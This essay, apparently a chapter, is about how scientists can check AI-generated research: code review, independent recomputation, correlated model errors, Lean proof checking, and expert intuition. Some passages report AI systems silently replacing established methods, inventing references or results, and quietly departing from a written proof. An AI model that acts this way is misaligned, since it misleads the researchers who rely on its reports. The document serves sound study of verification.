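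Help from an AI system did not make up for less reading. In an experiment with 288 researchers in 103 teams, some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant and some left most of the work to it. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams* reports that the teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results and the assisted teams 91%. But an earlier working paper on the experiment, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), reports that the teams without AI found significantly more major errors. The assisted teams found 0.4 more major errors per team than the AI-led ones. ChatGPT has improved a great deal since then. The figures also only compare the teams with one another, so they don't show what share of all the errors a careful reader finds.

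Scientists who use AI to write code mostly don't read it, or at least don't mention doing so. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 accounts from a survey in the summer of 2025. Each researcher described one recent task and how they judged the AI's output:

| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
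| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Compared the output with an earlier or known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague to review it | 2.0% |

Some researchers probably did more checking than they described. Still, their confidence in their own judgement was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their ability to do the task alone than to the checks they described. It was not reliably related to those checks, so a scientist's feeling of having checked the code is weak evidence of how she checked it.

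Peer reviewers are unlikely to read the code behind a result. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature journals. One scientist said about an error that an AI reviewer had reported, "Human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out". The scientist added that if the AI reviewer was right, the paper's core data were wrong.

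### When there is too much code to read

In an essay on Boston University's website, a biostatistician with a medical degree describes using AI during a summer project at a drug company to build software that finds research papers and extracts their statistics. The model's own checks failed to catch wrong statistics and missing results. When the author read the code, they found that the model had replaced established methods with one of its own without mentioning it. But nobody on the team could properly review the software engineering, so they only spot-checked the software's output.

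Even a reader with the right training doesn't have time to read all the code. At a careful pace of, say, 200 lines an hour, she would need more than ten hours for Nguyen's 2,100 lines. The FARS system wrote 100 papers in nine and a half days. If each paper came with 2,000 lines of code, she would need 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, to read it all.

Reading a random tenth of the code doesn't help much, because it has a one-in-ten chance of including a given wrong line. It is better to read the lines that affect the main result and search the rest for constants and fallbacks. That would probably have found the 0.27, but finding the wrong structure took someone who knew what the program should contain.

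Another shortcut is to have the agent write the program several times and read only the parts that differ. This can miss a mistake that the agent repeats in every version. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports that when coding agents submitted a wrong fix in all five attempts at a task, the five fixes were much more alike than fixes for unrelated tasks. That comparison is a weak test, since any two attempts at the same task will share some code, but the agents did tend to repeat the same mistake.

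## Recomputing a result by a different method

An AI agent that rewrites its own program may repeat its mistake, and so may a person who recalculates a result the same way. Suppose an AI system adds up a year of daily rain gauge readings. A hydrologist who adds the same column from the bottom up will catch a slip in the addition, but not a day that the system entered twice, because both sums include it. She could find that error by measuring the water in a tank that collected rain beside the gauge all year, because the tank doesn't depend on the column.

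Two checks are independent if a wrong result that passes one is no more likely than other wrong results to pass the other. They therefore can't share anything that could make both fail, such as an input, assumption, piece of code or difficult step. OPERA's test with short pulses used the same fibre and clock as the original measurement, so it was not an independent check of the timing. The comparison with LVD's muons was much closer to being independent.

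### How much a second check adds

In the earlier calculation, 785 results passed a scientist's check, and 120 of them, about 15%, were wrong. Suppose she runs a second check on these 785 results. On a fresh batch it would, like the first, catch 60% of wrong results and mistakenly flag 5% of right ones. What it adds depends on how much it overlaps with the first:

| Second check | Wrong results that pass both | Right results that pass both | Wrong among results that pass both |
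|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 48 | 632 | 7% |
| Catches only 30% of the errors that the first missed | 84 | 632 | 12% |
| Same blind spots and false alarms as the first | 120 | 665 | 15% |

The general formula is

P(wrong, given two passes) = w(1 − c)(1 − c₂) / [w(1 − c)(1 − c₂) + (1 − w)(1 − f)(1 − f₂)]

where c₂ is the share of errors missed by the first check that the second one catches, and f₂ is the share of right results passed by the first that the second flags. It is tempting to use the second check's overall catch rate for c₂, but this is correct only if the checks are independent.

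When a result and its recomputation by a different method agree to four digits, the match is seldom due to chance, so if both are wrong, the two calculations probably share an error. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

### Programs that different people wrote

Having different people do the work doesn't guarantee independence. In the 1980s some engineers proposed making critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and choosing each answer by a vote among the programs. This works best if the programs fail independently.

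Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

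In *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that some programmers had made equivalent mistakes because parts of the problem were harder than others. Other programmers had made apparently unrelated mistakes that still caused failures on the same inputs, because certain special cases were awkward in several parts of the program. The researchers doubted that using different programming languages would have helped much.

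The extra programs still helped, despite the shared failures. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while a majority vote among three failed on about 37. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. A scientist who gets a second program for a calculation can therefore expect a real benefit, but a much smaller one than she would calculate by multiplying the two failure rates. Inputs at the edge of what the method allows are worth checking by hand, because separate programs may fail on the same ones.

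### The supercooled water dispute

When two groups use different programs and disagree, finding the fault can take years. Water can stay liquid well below 0 °C if nothing triggers it to freeze. Some physicists suspected that this supercooled water could exist as two liquids, one denser than the other. Experiments are hard because the water freezes quickly, so researchers turned to computer models of its molecules.

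Limmer and Chandler (2011), chemists at Berkeley, argued in *The putative liquid-liquid transition is a liquid-solid transition in atomistic models of water* that the models have only one liquid phase, and that other researchers had mistaken water turning into ice for a second liquid. Pablo Debenedetti's group at Princeton disagreed. In *Metastable liquid–liquid transition in a molecular model of water* (2014), Palmer, Martelli and colleagues used six different methods of sampling the arrangements of the molecules and reported two liquids and ice in ST2, a model that Limmer and Chandler had also studied.

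Agreement among the six methods was good evidence against an error in any one of them, but it did not explain the Berkeley result. Each side could also reasonably explain how the other might be wrong, since a simulation that is too short can miss a phase of water or make a temporary state look like a phase. The argument continued until Princeton researchers examined the Berkeley program, which simulated motion in short bursts and gave the molecules new velocities at the start of each one. Palmer, Haji-Akbari and colleagues (2018) reported in the *Journal of Chemical Physics* that the program assigned these velocities incorrectly. With that step corrected, it also found two liquids.

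The groups detected the problem only because they had used different programs. If Princeton had borrowed the Berkeley code, both would probably have reported one liquid. A scientist whose simulation disagrees with an AI agent's should compare intermediate results as well as the final answers. She can give both programs the same fixed arrangement of molecules and compare the energies, which tests the forces. Then she can let the molecules move and check that their average kinetic energy matches the chosen temperature, which tests the velocities. Even if the programs agree, this would not show whether ST2 behaves like real water, because both simulate the same model.

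### The electron's magnetic moment

Sometimes even comparing the parts seems to show no error. An electron acts like a tiny magnet, and theorists calculate the magnet's strength as a series of ever smaller terms. The tenth-order term involves 12,672 Feynman diagrams, and two groups evaluated the resulting integrals by random sampling. For the diagrams without a certain kind of loop, Aoyama, Kinoshita and Nio (2019) obtained 7.668 ± 0.159. Volkov (2019), who used a different method to cancel the infinities that arise in the calculation, obtained 6.793 ± 0.090. The gap was almost five times the combined uncertainty.

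Aoyama, Hayakawa and colleagues (2025) split this part of the calculation into 389 pieces and compared the two methods' results for each. No single piece differed significantly, but in 98 pieces with a common structure the small differences tended to go the same way, and together they made up the gap between the methods. The gap disappeared when the group recalculated those pieces with more samples. It had been less than half the uncertainty of the best measurement of the electron's magnetism, so comparing the theory with experiment could not have revealed it.

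### When AI models check one another

Asking a second AI model to check the first takes little effort and sometimes works. In the C-parameter project, Claude assumed that low-energy radiation changes C in proportion to its momentum, when the change is quadratic. GPT eventually solved the integral that Claude had set up wrongly. Schwartz then had Claude write out every calculation in detail and had GPT and Gemini check them. He considered agreement among all three a good sign, but when he checked the work himself, he found a few places where all three had missed terms.

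One of these involved MS-bar subtraction, a convention for removing infinite quantities from a calculation. The convention removes a term of ln(4π) along with the infinity, so a leftover ln(4π) may mean that someone misapplied it. None of the models could resolve the leftover term in Schwartz's calculation. They may have learned the convention from the same textbooks and papers. All three had also contributed to the project plan, and GPT and Gemini were reading Claude's working instead of starting afresh. Similarly, the 27 programs were written from one specification, and the three models that overlooked the flaw in Hsu's criterion had all read the same paper.

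*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have matched only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that errors became more similar as models improved. Both studies predate the current models and mostly concern short questions, so they don't show how often two current agents would make the same mistake in a long derivation.

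Their finding affects how much agreement is worth. Suppose two models each get 30% of answers wrong, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they give the same answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, about 10% of their shared answers will be wrong. But if they tend to fail on the same hard questions, so that both are wrong 20% of the time, that share rises to about 17%. That is still better than one model's 30% error rate, but adding a third and fourth model with the same weaknesses would help little.

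It is often better to change the method than the model. Suppose an AI system reports that the integral of ln(1 + x)/x from 0 to 1 is π²/12, or 0.8225. A reader can estimate the area from the height of the curve at three points, which a calculator gives as 1 at the start, 0.8109 in the middle and 0.6931 at the end. Simpson's rule, which counts the middle height four times, gives

(1 + 4 × 0.8109 + 0.6931) / 6 ≈ 0.8228

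An agent that confused this integral with the well-known integral of −ln(1 − x)/x would have reported π²/6, twice the correct value. The estimate from the three heights exposes that error because it doesn't use the agent's algebra, but it doesn't check whether this was the right integral to calculate.

For a harder problem, someone may already have a second method. An account that appears alongside *AI and Chiral Fermions*, a post on the mathematician Peter Woit's blog, describes Claude's calculation of how six particles scatter in a simplified theory. Claude used known methods to reach nine loops, a level of accuracy that physicists had regarded as a major challenge. Anthropic sent the result to Lance Dixon, a physicist who had techniques for validating it. The less those techniques share with Claude's, the more independent his validation was.

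### What a proof checker adds

Formal proof checking is a more independent method than review by a language model, which may accept a step because it resembles steps in other proofs. Lean, a formal proof checker, accepts only steps that follow logically. But a proof that Lean accepts may establish a different statement from the one the scientist intended.

A formal statement in Lean can differ from the claim it is meant to express in ways that are easy to miss. For whole numbers that can't be negative, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula that subtracts one population from another can give 0 when the intended answer is negative. A proof can also be valid but uninformative. If an agent assumes that a cup of coffee is both hotter than 90 °C and cooler than 60 °C, any conclusion about it can be proved in Lean, because anything follows from a contradiction.

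Medvedev and colleagues found that people needed to review an agent's assumptions and conclusions even after Lean had accepted its proof. The reviewer saw them only at that point and could reject them. Seven of the eight runs took more than one round of review, and one took six.

Another check is whether the proof is complete. A Lean programmer can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of famous problems as formal statements, counts a proof as a solution only if it contains no "sorry" and uses no axioms beyond three standard ones. A single command lists the axioms that a proof relies on, so this check takes limited effort. The collection also marks its statements of two problems, the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem, as incomplete, so even a correct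 proof of either statement would not solve the problem.

### Whether OpenAI proved the right theorem

In September 2026 a proof of one of these problems showed why the statement matters. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can blow up, meaning that its speed grows without limit within a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Under A and B, flows always stay smooth, while under C and D they can break down. A and C concern unbounded space, and B and D concern a space that repeats in every direction.

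According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found a proof of statement C of the problem, which also gave statement D, about 88 hours after the first agents were launched. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Howlett (2026) wrote in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the check "all but guarantees" the proof is correct.

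The proof depends on an external force on the fluid. The force is smooth, and OpenAI mentioned it in the announcement, but it has a particular form that makes the flow break down. Most experts had been working on the problem without a force. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that three mathematicians soon posted a proof that the breakdown disappears if the force is removed, so the method can't be extended to the unforced problem. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, thinks the Clay problem is settled but the most important problem is still unsolved.

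Defenders of the choice of problem include Diego Córdoba, who developed the underlying approach with Luis Martínez-Zoroa and points out that every known fluid is under some external force. Charles Fefferman's official problem description from 2000 also explicitly allows a force in statement C. Both sides can accept the proof as valid because they disagree about which question matters, which a proof checker can't settle.

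A narrower worry is that the formal theorem might differ from Fefferman's statement. A reader can compare OpenAI's theorem with Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, which gives all four statements in Lean and exists in a copy from May 2026, before the proof. Comparing two statements takes expertise, but far less work than reading a 166-page proof.

### Whether Lean checked the written proof

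OpenAI published a written proof alongside the Lean code, and in October a group of mathematicians showed that the two did not match. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, begin with a simple example of how this can happen. It uses the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model returned a Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, though the written proof was still wrong. Anyone can see the error by setting x = 0, where the expression equals 1 but the false factors give −1.

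An AI system that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it has no reason to preserve the original argument, and if that argument is wrong it has to find another. Bastounis and colleagues describe two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work:

- **A weaker estimate.** One step reverses a differentiation and needs a limit on how sharply the resulting function can vary. To control its first m derivatives, the written proof requires control of m + 4 derivatives of the original function. The closest Lean theorems require m + 5, so they don't establish the written claim.
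- **A different argument.** Another step limits the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region. The written proof relies on a published theorem for part of this. The Lean code takes a route that doesn't need the theorem, and it arrives at a different limit.

Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about each step, and it described the mismatch in just over three minutes. They found checking the comparisons by hand "delicate and highly time consuming". They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and the extra derivative may be harmless because the functions involved have derivatives of every order. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns all possible texts, so an expert can still compare one paper with its code.

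Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, said at a meeting in late October that the AI companies are doing only one part of the job.

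If the Lean proof differs from the written one, it is better evidence for the theorem than a line-by-line translation would be, because it is less likely to share a gap in the written argument, but it is weaker evidence that the written argument is correct. A mathematician who needs only the theorem can rely on the Lean code once she has checked the formal statement and the axioms. If she wants to use the estimate with m + 4 derivatives in her own work, she has to check it herself.

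Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the Lean code compiled as expected and that mathematicians seem to agree the proof is correct, though he and others find the paper very hard to learn from (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). OpenAI has since announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists, which is part of another Clay problem, but Hindustan Times reports that the company has not released the 1,147 pages. A committee of five physicists first wants to be convinced that the proof is correct, so mathematicians outside the committee can't yet check it by any method.

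*Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026), a November paper on a variant of the equations, is more open about the mismatch. It lists places where its formal and written proofs differ and says that Lean verified the three main theorems but not every intermediate estimate. The paper also corrects errors and missing conditions in the text that came to light during formalization. It says that nobody outside the project has reviewed the formal proof.

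## When expert intuition about anomalies can be trusted

Recomputing a result takes much longer than reading it, so scientists have to choose which results to recompute, and they often choose by feel. A geologist might look through an AI agent's table of rock ages and sense that something is wrong without being able to say what. How much she should trust that intuition depends on how she learned it.

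### Two conditions for skilled intuition

In 2009 Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, two psychologists who had expected to disagree about intuition, published what they agreed on. Klein had studied fire commanders, who could usually pick a good course of action without comparing it with any other. Kahneman had studied people's errors, beginning with his own. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew who would do well. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost useless as predictions, but he remained confident in them.

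Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, adopt Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition. Something in the situation acts as a cue, and the cue brings back a pattern from memory. People notice that a friend on the phone sounds tired in the same way. For an intuition to be skilled, two conditions must hold:

- The environment must have stable regularities, so that certain cues reliably go with certain outcomes.
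- The person must have had long practice in that environment, with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified the cues they were using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. By contrast, experts who forecast political events years ahead did no better than newspaper readers, probably because history isn't regular enough.

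Practice can also teach the wrong lesson if the feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected the patients and his hunches seemed to be right.

Confidence doesn't show whether an intuition is skilled. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. Checking this takes seconds, yet about half of the students asked at leading American universities gave the wrong answer.

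Kahneman and Klein add that people's confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on its quality. An AI agent's report can fit together perfectly and still be wrong if the agent took the text, tables and figures from the same faulty run.

Experts also have trouble telling where their own expertise ends. Auditors can be good at judging hard data, such as unpaid invoices, but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the rule. A scientist who is good at finding honest mistakes in her students' work may likewise be poor at noticing data that an AI agent made up.

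### Two results that experts refused to believe

Most physicists did not believe the OPERA experiment's report in September 2011 that neutrinos travel faster than light. The physicist Jim Al-Khalili promised to eat his boxer shorts on live television if the result held up. The skeptics were right, and they had several sources of experience to draw on.

Physicists had good reasons to doubt OPERA's report that neutrinos travel faster than light by 25 parts in a million. Relativity had passed a century of tests. Neutrinos and light from a supernova seen in 1987, about 168,000 light-years away, had also reached the Earth within hours of each other, whereas neutrinos as fast as OPERA's would have arrived about four years early. The supernova's neutrinos had roughly a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, so this comparison did not settle the matter. But Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow soon calculated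 that neutrinos as fast as OPERA's would lose much of their energy on the way by emitting electrons and positrons, and the neutrinos that reached Gran Sasso had not. Particle physicists had also seen many surprising signals disappear after further work, which is the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein say reliable intuition requires.

They disbelieved the result without knowing where the error was. Some suspected the statistical matching of neutrinos to long proton pulses, but the test with short pulses ruled that out as the cause. The faults turned out to be in a cable and a clock.

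Crystallographers were just as sure that Dan Shechtman's result was a mistake, and they were wrong. In April 1982 Shechtman, a materials scientist working at the US National Bureau of Standards, examined an aluminium-manganese alloy that had cooled extremely fast from the molten state. Its diffraction pattern had sharp spots, a sign of well-ordered atoms. The pattern also looked the same after a tenth of a turn, which was impossible for a crystal according to the textbooks.

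The textbooks had a proof. At the time, a crystal meant an arrangement of atoms that repeats at regular intervals. In a flat repeating pattern, two basic steps lead from any point to all the equivalent points. A rotation that leaves the pattern unchanged must turn each basic step into a combination of whole numbers of steps. The four whole numbers that describe the rotation form a small table, and the two on its diagonal add up to

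2 cos θ

where θ is the angle. So 2 cos θ has to be a whole number, which leaves only 60°, 90°, 120°, 180° and the full turn. For a tenth of a turn it is 1.62, and for a fifth of a turn it is 0.62.

The proof is correct, but it applies only to repeating patterns. Crystallographers had wrongly assumed that only a repeating pattern gives sharp spots. Atoms in the materials now called quasicrystals follow a strict order that never repeats.

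The head of Shechtman's group gave him a crystallography textbook to read and later asked him to leave the group. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, insisted until his death in 1994 that Shechtman had misread twinned crystals, which are ordinary crystals that have grown together at an angle. Shechtman had checked small areas of the sample for twins in 1982 and found none. Opinion shifted after 1987, when researchers grew quasicrystals large enough for X-ray diffraction, the method crystallographers trusted most. Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

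The crystallographers seemed to meet both conditions, because crystals are highly regular and the field had 70 years of practice with X-ray diffraction. But that practice was with crystals big enough for X-rays, most of which had formed slowly, whereas Shechtman's alloy had cooled at about a million degrees a second. Kahneman and Klein give a similar example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel frame has unexpectedly lost its heat shielding.

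Crystallographers also got faulty feedback. One who saw a forbidden pattern and put it down to twinning did not find out that this was wrong. After Shechtman published, some went back to their old notebooks and found such patterns that they had explained away.

Asking what else would have to be wrong if the result were right separates the two cases better than asking how strongly anybody disbelieved it. Much of tested physics would have had to be wrong for the neutrino result to be right, whereas the quasicrystals conflicted with a definition and an assumption but with no earlier measurement. This difference is easier to see afterwards. Disbelief in startling results is also usually right because most of them are wrong, so a sceptic can build up a good record without much skill.

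### Reviewers and planted errors

Famous cases can't show how often experts notice errors, but some medical journals have measured this by planting errors in papers and sending them to reviewers.

In a trial published in *JAMA* in 1998, Godlee et al. took a paper a journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. Neither hiding who had written the paper nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports made a difference to the number of weaknesses they found.

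Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested training by randomly assigning 607 *BMJ* reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught course or no course. They sent all the reviewers the same three papers over the study period, each with nine major and five minor errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper.

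| Test paper | Planted | Found on average |
|---|---|---|
| Godlee et al. | 8 weaknesses | 2 (25%) |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 major errors | 2.58 (29%) |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 major errors | 2.71 (30%) |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 major errors | 3.0 (33%) |

Training had only a slight effect. This is expected under Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since a short course does not provide long practice with feedback. Reviewers at another journal, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, missed on average two-thirds of the ten major errors in a test paper, and about 7% recommended accepting it.

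These figures count what reviewers wrote down, which may be less than they noticed. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, cited an experiment with eight planted errors as evidence that peer review doesn't work. Letters in *Times Higher Education* from Wells and Trisha Greenhalgh, an Oxford professor of primary care, disputed his argument. Greenhalgh had been one of the reviewers in the experiment. She had listed three fatal flaws, said that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted, but they never asked. By the journal's count she had missed most of the errors, although her verdict on the paper was right.

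Her point is a good one, but it can't explain all the misses, because reviewers who recommended publication had no reason to stop at three flaws. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who rejected a paper had reported more errors than the others. In each paper, the error reviewers found most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected the paper pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest.

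### Experts judging AI-written papers

Comparable figures for human experts judging AI-written science are hard to find. Luo and colleagues found that an audit of the manuscript alone did barely better than chance, but the auditor was a language model, as *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) notes.

The closest study is an evaluation of FARS, the paper-writing system mentioned earlier. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, report on a run that produced 166 papers, all about AI. Volunteer reviewers, most of them doctoral students, wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers. They had the code, logs and raw output, and had to check the papers' claims against these. They flagged integrity problems, such as invented references or results that nobody could verify, in 39 of the 140 papers.

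Nobody planted these problems, so the share that the reviewers missed is unknown. The company that built the system also ran the evaluation. Two patterns are still informative. Reviewers were most confident when they were most negative, with an average confidence of 4.30 out of 5 when they gave a paper the lowest rating and 3.46 when they gave the highest rating that any paper received. They also flagged integrity problems in 43.5% of the reviews that gave the lowest rating and 2.0% of those that gave the highest.

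Tang and colleagues take the second pattern to mean that integrity problems are concentrated in the weakest papers. It could also arise because reviewers lower their rating when they find an invented result, and may search less thoroughly when they like a paper. Among the *BMJ* reviewers, who all had the same paper, those who didn't reject it also found fewer of its errors.

### Whether AI results meet the conditions

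The first condition asks whether AI errors follow regularities that experts have met before. Some do. *AI for Auto-Research* and other surveys list the same faults again and again, and *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) describes four that Luo and colleagues found in two AI research systems:

- choosing test sets that favour the new method
- letting test data leak into the training data
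- misusing a measure of performance
- picking the best result afterwards

People do all of these too, so an experienced reviewer knows what to look for.

AI systems and people make errors in different combinations. A person who can prove a difficult theorem doesn't make basic arithmetic mistakes that ruin the argument, so a reader who sees sophisticated work can usually take the basics for granted. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) reports that AI systems break this pattern. An AI's proof may look flawless and yet assert something like "all odd numbers are prime", and the same system may solve a hard problem that experts get wrong. Newer models make fewer such blunders, but experts' sense of which errors occur together still comes from reading human work.

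Klowden and Tao describe how mathematicians have relied on a proof's "smell" to become suspicious before finding the actual flaw. This worked because authors with poor intuition also tended to make superficial mistakes. AI systems remove many of those mistakes whether or not the argument is correct. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of manuscripts are wrong, and careless slips appear in half of the wrong ones and a fifth of the right ones. A manuscript without slips then has a 21% chance of being wrong. If an AI system removes the slips from all its manuscripts, that chance rises to 30%, but a reader who keeps her old habits will still judge a manuscript as if the chance were 21%.

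Reviewers may be less easily impressed by polish than this suggests. In the FARS reviews, presentation got the highest average score (2.46 out of 4, against 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution), but it correlated least with the overall rating (0.45, against 0.65 for soundness and 0.74 for contribution). These reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had instructions to be suspicious.

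Most scientists lack the second condition, quick and clear feedback. Peer reviewers rarely learn whether a paper they approved was wrong. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites average delays of nine to eighteen months between submission and publication, and any correction comes later still. Nguyen had much better feedback in his cosmology project, because the reference code showed within minutes whether a change had worked. Schwartz had chosen a problem he could solve himself.

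Scientists can also get feedback that makes their intuition look more reliable than it is. In the earlier example of 1,000 results, a check flagged 180 of the 300 wrong ones and 35 of the 700 right ones. If the check is a scientist's intuition and she investigates only the results it flags, she will find that she was right about 180 of 215, or 84%. She won't find out about the 120 wrong results that felt fine. To learn about those, she has to check a random sample of the results that didn't bother her.

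### Whether people can learn AI's typical errors

Researchers wrote down the nurses' cues and used them to train new nurses, and the programme spread widely. Scientists who supervise AI agents could do the same with the signs they have learned to notice, such as a constant nobody can explain or a complete output file from a failed run. Trainees would have plenty of errors to practise on. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* cites a test of one AI research system in which four of seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. What they learn from one model may also apply to others, since Kim and colleagues found that large models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

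The argument against trusting expert intuition is that the models change faster than people can learn. A scientist who fully checks two AI results a week will have checked about 35 after four months. If 30% are wrong, she has seen about ten errors, which is enough to learn an obvious pattern but not a subtle one, and by then she may be using a different model. Developers also train models to avoid the errors that users notice. Taloni and colleagues found that even without retraining, better instructions can remove most of the telltale faults from invented datasets. Agents also differ from one another, and in simulations by Gunsilius and colleagues, some models reported false findings far more often than others.

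Signs that depend on a model's style, such as a favourite phrase or repeated last digits, can vanish with the next release. Signs that depend on the task are likely to last, because any agent that has to hand in something will be tempted to make up a result when a download fails or a simulation won't converge. Neither kind helps much outside the scientist's own field. Hsu, whose paper on nonlinear quantum mechanics drew the criticisms described earlier, warned in The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* that even experts can miss AI mistakes, and that doctoral students who use AI in frontier research are likely to produce "large volumes of subtly incorrect output".

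### Acting on the feeling that something is off

Suppose a scientist feels uneasy about 30% of wrong results, roughly the share of planted errors that reviewers found, and about 10% of right ones. If 30% of all results are wrong, a result that makes her uneasy has a 56% chance of being wrong, which is enough reason to check it more closely but not to discard it. A result that feels fine still has a 25% chance of being wrong. If she is suspicious of everything that comes from an AI system, so that right results bother her as often as wrong ones, her unease doesn't help her tell them apart.

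The geologist has to turn her unease into a specific suspicion before she can test it. Kahneman and Klein recommend an exercise called a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and each member spends two minutes writing down why. The geologist could imagine that the rock ages are wrong and write down possible causes, such as the agent mixing up two samples or using an outdated decay constant. Mixing up the samples would put a young rock beneath an old one, and an outdated constant would shift every age by the same proportion, so she would check for each differently.

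In 2011, Edward Nelson claimed that the Peano axioms, the basic rules of arithmetic, contradict each other. Mathematicians believed the axioms were consistent, but they still read his argument. They found a subtle flaw in it, and Nelson agreed and withdrew the claim. Pauling's suspicion about quasicrystals was also specific enough to test, but his mistake was to keep it after the tests had contradicted it.

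If the geologist's checks find nothing, she can trust the ages about as much as any others that have passed the same checks. She should write down what she suspects before checking and what she finds afterwards, and do the same for a few results that seem fine. After 50 or so entries, she can compare how often the results in each group were wrong, which is feedback she doesn't otherwise get from working with the agent.

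## Which checks machines can do

Keeping such a record and following up every suspicion takes time. If one AI system can reliably find another's mistakes, a scientist might be able to leave the checking to software and not need to learn the checks herself.

Software is better at running checks than at choosing them or interpreting failures, so how safe it is to rely on software depends on which of these it does. If an AI agent simulates what happens to a 200 mg dose of a drug in the body, a program can add up the drug in the blood, tissues and urine at every simulated hour and compare the total with 200 mg. But somebody has to think of this test and decide what it means if the total is only 184 mg. The code may be losing drug through an error, or the liver may have turned 16 mg into a compound that the simulation doesn't track.

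### Unit checkers

Several tools, including the one in *SA4U* (2022), look for unit errors by static analysis, which means examining a program without running it. They can flag code that adds a distance in feet to one in metres, if they have the unit of each variable.

Research programs often don't record their units of measure. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024) describes a checker that its developers tried on parts of a widely used weather model. Where the documentation lacked units, they worked them out from the code and from the textbooks and papers behind it. They conclude that this process can be only partly automatic because it depends on what the programmer intended. The checker also exposed an undocumented unit conversion, which was not a bug.

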